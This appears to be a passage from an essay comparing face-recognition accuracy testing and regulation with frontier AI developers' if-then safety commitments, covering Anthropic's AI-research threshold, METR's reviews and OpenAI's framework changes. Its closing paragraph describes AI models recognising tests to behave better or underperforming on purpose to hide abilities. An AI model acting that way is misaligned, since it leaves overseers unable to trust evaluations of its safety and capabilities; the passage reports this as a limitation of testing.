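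The clearest candidates are people whom a filter blocks by mistake. If Astra's protections flag legitimate security work, they hinder people who defend computer systems for a living, while most users never notice. It is unclear whether some defenders are affected more than others, and a developer that published only an overall rate of mistaken flags would hide the answer. An overall rate would also hide a filter that works well in English but badly in another language. NIST's demographic tables seem to have helped some companies narrow their gaps, which suggests that it would be worth breaking down safeguard results by type of user and language before anyone asks for this in a lawsuit.

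### What people do with the results

In the wrongful arrests, someone usually had information that should have stopped the process, such as an alibi or a visible pregnancy. People who test frontier models face a similar but less dramatic problem, because they must judge how much a result proves while working for a company that wants to release the model.

Outside reviewers are the main check, and in 2026 METR received unusually good access to Anthropic's evidence on whether AI was speeding up its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to speed up. Readers could see METR's conclusions about risk but only part of the basis for them. Virginia's study of face recognition was similarly limited because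 the state's police ran no searches to report, though secrecy was not the reason.

Good access did not produce agreement either. Anthropic's threshold would apply if AI sped up its progress by a factor of 2, and in August the company reported a smaller factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but described it as plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

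In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's later assessment, which covers the year to October, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project. On an internal version of a public capability index, Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months.

### Wording a threshold on the speed of progress

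No index of AI ability could reliably distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from the threshold of 2. In the policy's example of normal progress, a developer each year uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that speed would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain, while a speed-up of 1.97 would give about a 76-fold gain.

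Whether a frontier AI rule triggered by test results takes effect may depend on the choice of measure. In face recognition, errors on the same NIST mugshots halved every 1.1 or 1.8 years, depending on whether the test used a match threshold. A rule triggered by a set rate of progress could have applied under one measure but not the other.

Anthropic has had trouble with the wording for two years.

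| Date | Change to the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added, for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split in two: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Policy rewritten; one test was whether AI could compress two years of progress into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified that this meant progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers |
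| July 2026 | Ruled out cases where overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI is speeding it up |
| November 2026 | Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold |

The April clarification changes the threshold a great deal. In the example above, if computing power still grows threefold a year, a gain of 81 times requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to progress three times as fast. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, researchers would have to work as if they were nine times as fast, or about ten times after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find.

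If Anthropic had counted researchers' productivity, doubling it would have met the threshold. In the same model, that doubling speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.41 and overall progress by only about 1.2. The two readings therefore differ by a factor of four or five in how much AI must help. Anthropic says it always meant the stricter one. A forecaster who assumed the other would have expected the threshold to be reached years of progress too early, or at least several models too early.

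The July change is harder to judge. If AI tools tripled the speed of research while a chip shortage slowed it by the same factor, progress would look constant, and under the current wording Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement, and that a trend held steady by opposing forces may stay steady. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Virginia never defined "minimal performance variations", but its officials could ignore the clause, whereas Anthropic has had to decide how to apply its threshold.

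It did so in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing. According to Zinner, the company said on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its work, not on anything its existing models had shown. The day before, it had published a safety document in which it said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

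Using a forecast as the trigger makes sense because benchmark results describe past research. NIST's identification tests, for example, did not record the arrival of neural networks until 2018. But a forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. In October it had warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

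### Pressure when a threshold comes near

The police chiefs' stricter setting on the national database lasted a month, until forces complained about lost leads. Frontier developers face similar pressure to loosen their rules, but from competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk", and that its April 2025 framework changed this. The new framework ties release to safeguards and lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

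Anthropic's change was larger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy required a pause if protections were not ready. The February 2026 rewrite removed the unconditional promise. Semafor quoted an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

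The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry measures on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors can show this and Anthropic has fallen behind their standard. It would also "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

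When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for AI research, its policy therefore did not require a halt. The policy called for heavier security research, detailed logging of all critical AI development, systematic checks on how the company's models behave, and outside review of risk reports. Read literally, it did not make even that review compulsory, because the requirement applies only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it met the threshold because of what it expects, not because any current model has crossed it. METR had reviewed the August report anyway.

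The timing of some changes looks suspicious. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first put the standard into effect. It published the February 2026 rewrite of its policy two weeks after saying that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, and the current policy no longer has that threshold. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework when Astra came close to the top level.

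Some of this is coincidence. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including seven times between March 2025 and July 2026, so there was nearly always a recent revision. Particular changes also had their own reasons. Anthropic argued that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that insider theft would hardly affect that risk. The missing threshold had required the company to explain how it was controlling risks from misaligned models, and that duty continues in its regular risk reports. OpenAI's new monitoring made its rules more expensive to follow. Even so, anyone forecasting when a developer will restrict a model also has to forecast whether the rule will change, and the rule is most likely to be under review when a model is close to triggering it.

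Changes in staff can matter as much as changes in the text of the rules. Axon's ethics board broke up three years before the company returned to face recognition. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, a month before it had to decide about Astra. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

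### The case for such rules, and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made the general argument for if-then commitments in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under such a commitment, a developer must have certain protections in place if its model has a certain ability, and must delay if they are not ready. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help to make a weapon can still agree on what to do if it does. The commitment restricts developers only once the ability appears, but gives them a reason to start building protections early.

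The face recognition debate would have gone better if city councils had decided in advance which test, on which photographs, would justify a new vote. Boston police commissioner Gross and the ACLU could not agree on how dangerous the technology was, but a council might still have agreed on a test. Portland came closest when it promised to revisit its ban after adopting a model of regulation, but it named no test.

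There is now some evidence that if-then rules change behaviour. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its framework required it to, and Anthropic applied expensive protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that they were necessary. Neither example is conclusive. OpenAI's announcement came after the Hugging Face breach, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as one of two reasons for the company's stricter approach, and OpenAI might have slowed down anyway. But apart from Axon's own pause, nothing in Virginia's or Axon's rules held back a product that its seller wanted to ship and the law allowed.

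Critics mostly accept the structure but doubt the commitments. In the newsletter article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but complained that the parts on safeguards generally did not say how much assurance was enough, so the document was not "much of a commitment". E* is missing here too. After Astra reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI strengthened its protections "significantly", which is as vague as the "significantly more accurate" that did not satisfy Axon's ethics board.

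thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's analysis, objects that Anthropic's rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when they made important decisions. That complaint survives even if the new policy is better, because the value of an if-then commitment lies in others being able to plan around it. Anthropic's defence is that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the pace to careless ones. The argument may well be right. It was also available in 2023, when the company made the promise, so a reader has to wonder which of today's commitments will look unaffordable in two years.

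The critics have the stronger case on wording and enforcement, and Karnofsky on whether to have a rule at all. An outside body that ran the tests and could make developers act on the results would answer much of the criticism. Anthropic itself writes that third parties with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations.

### Where the comparison fails

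Face recognition improved quickly by the standards of most technologies, but the lowest miss rate on NIST's 2013 mugshots took almost five years to fall from 4.1% to 0.23%. Frontier models went from almost nothing to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months. Faster progress makes forecast errors shorter in months. If progress were five times as fast, the five-year window from the 2010 forecasts would shrink to one year. But the time needed to build a safeguard, test it and train people to use it does not shrink by the same factor, so an error of fewer months can do more damage.

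NIST has been testing face recognition in some form for decades, on images that developers never see, and it has no product to sell. No frontier AI test has a comparable history. Developers run many of the tests on their own models, choose which results to publish and replace tests that are no longer useful. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to NIST's role, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

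Errors in face recognition also come one at a time, so the Met could count its false alerts, compare rates between years and change a setting. Nobody can learn the failure rate of a safeguard against biological weapons by waiting for failures. Testing has limits too. If a safeguard never fails in n independent trials, this shows only that its failure rate is probably below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million trials without a failure, all of them as sophisticated as the attacks it will face. So it can be right to restrict a model on weaker evidence than a city would need to ban a camera, and an extra month's delay does little harm compared with a safeguard failure.

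Frontier AI developers have more control over their products after release than face recognition vendors do. British police ran an outdated face-matching algorithm for years while newer versions were available. OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on computers they control, so they can tighten a filter for every user at once or withdraw a feature, as long as nobody has stolen or published the model.

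The last difference may be the most serious for anyone extending a trend. A face recognition algorithm gives the same two photographs the same score in NIST's laboratory as in a police station. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Either behaviour would make a model look safer than it is, because its conduct scores would be too high or its capability scores too low. Steadily improving safety scores could then partly reflect successive models getting better at recognising tests.
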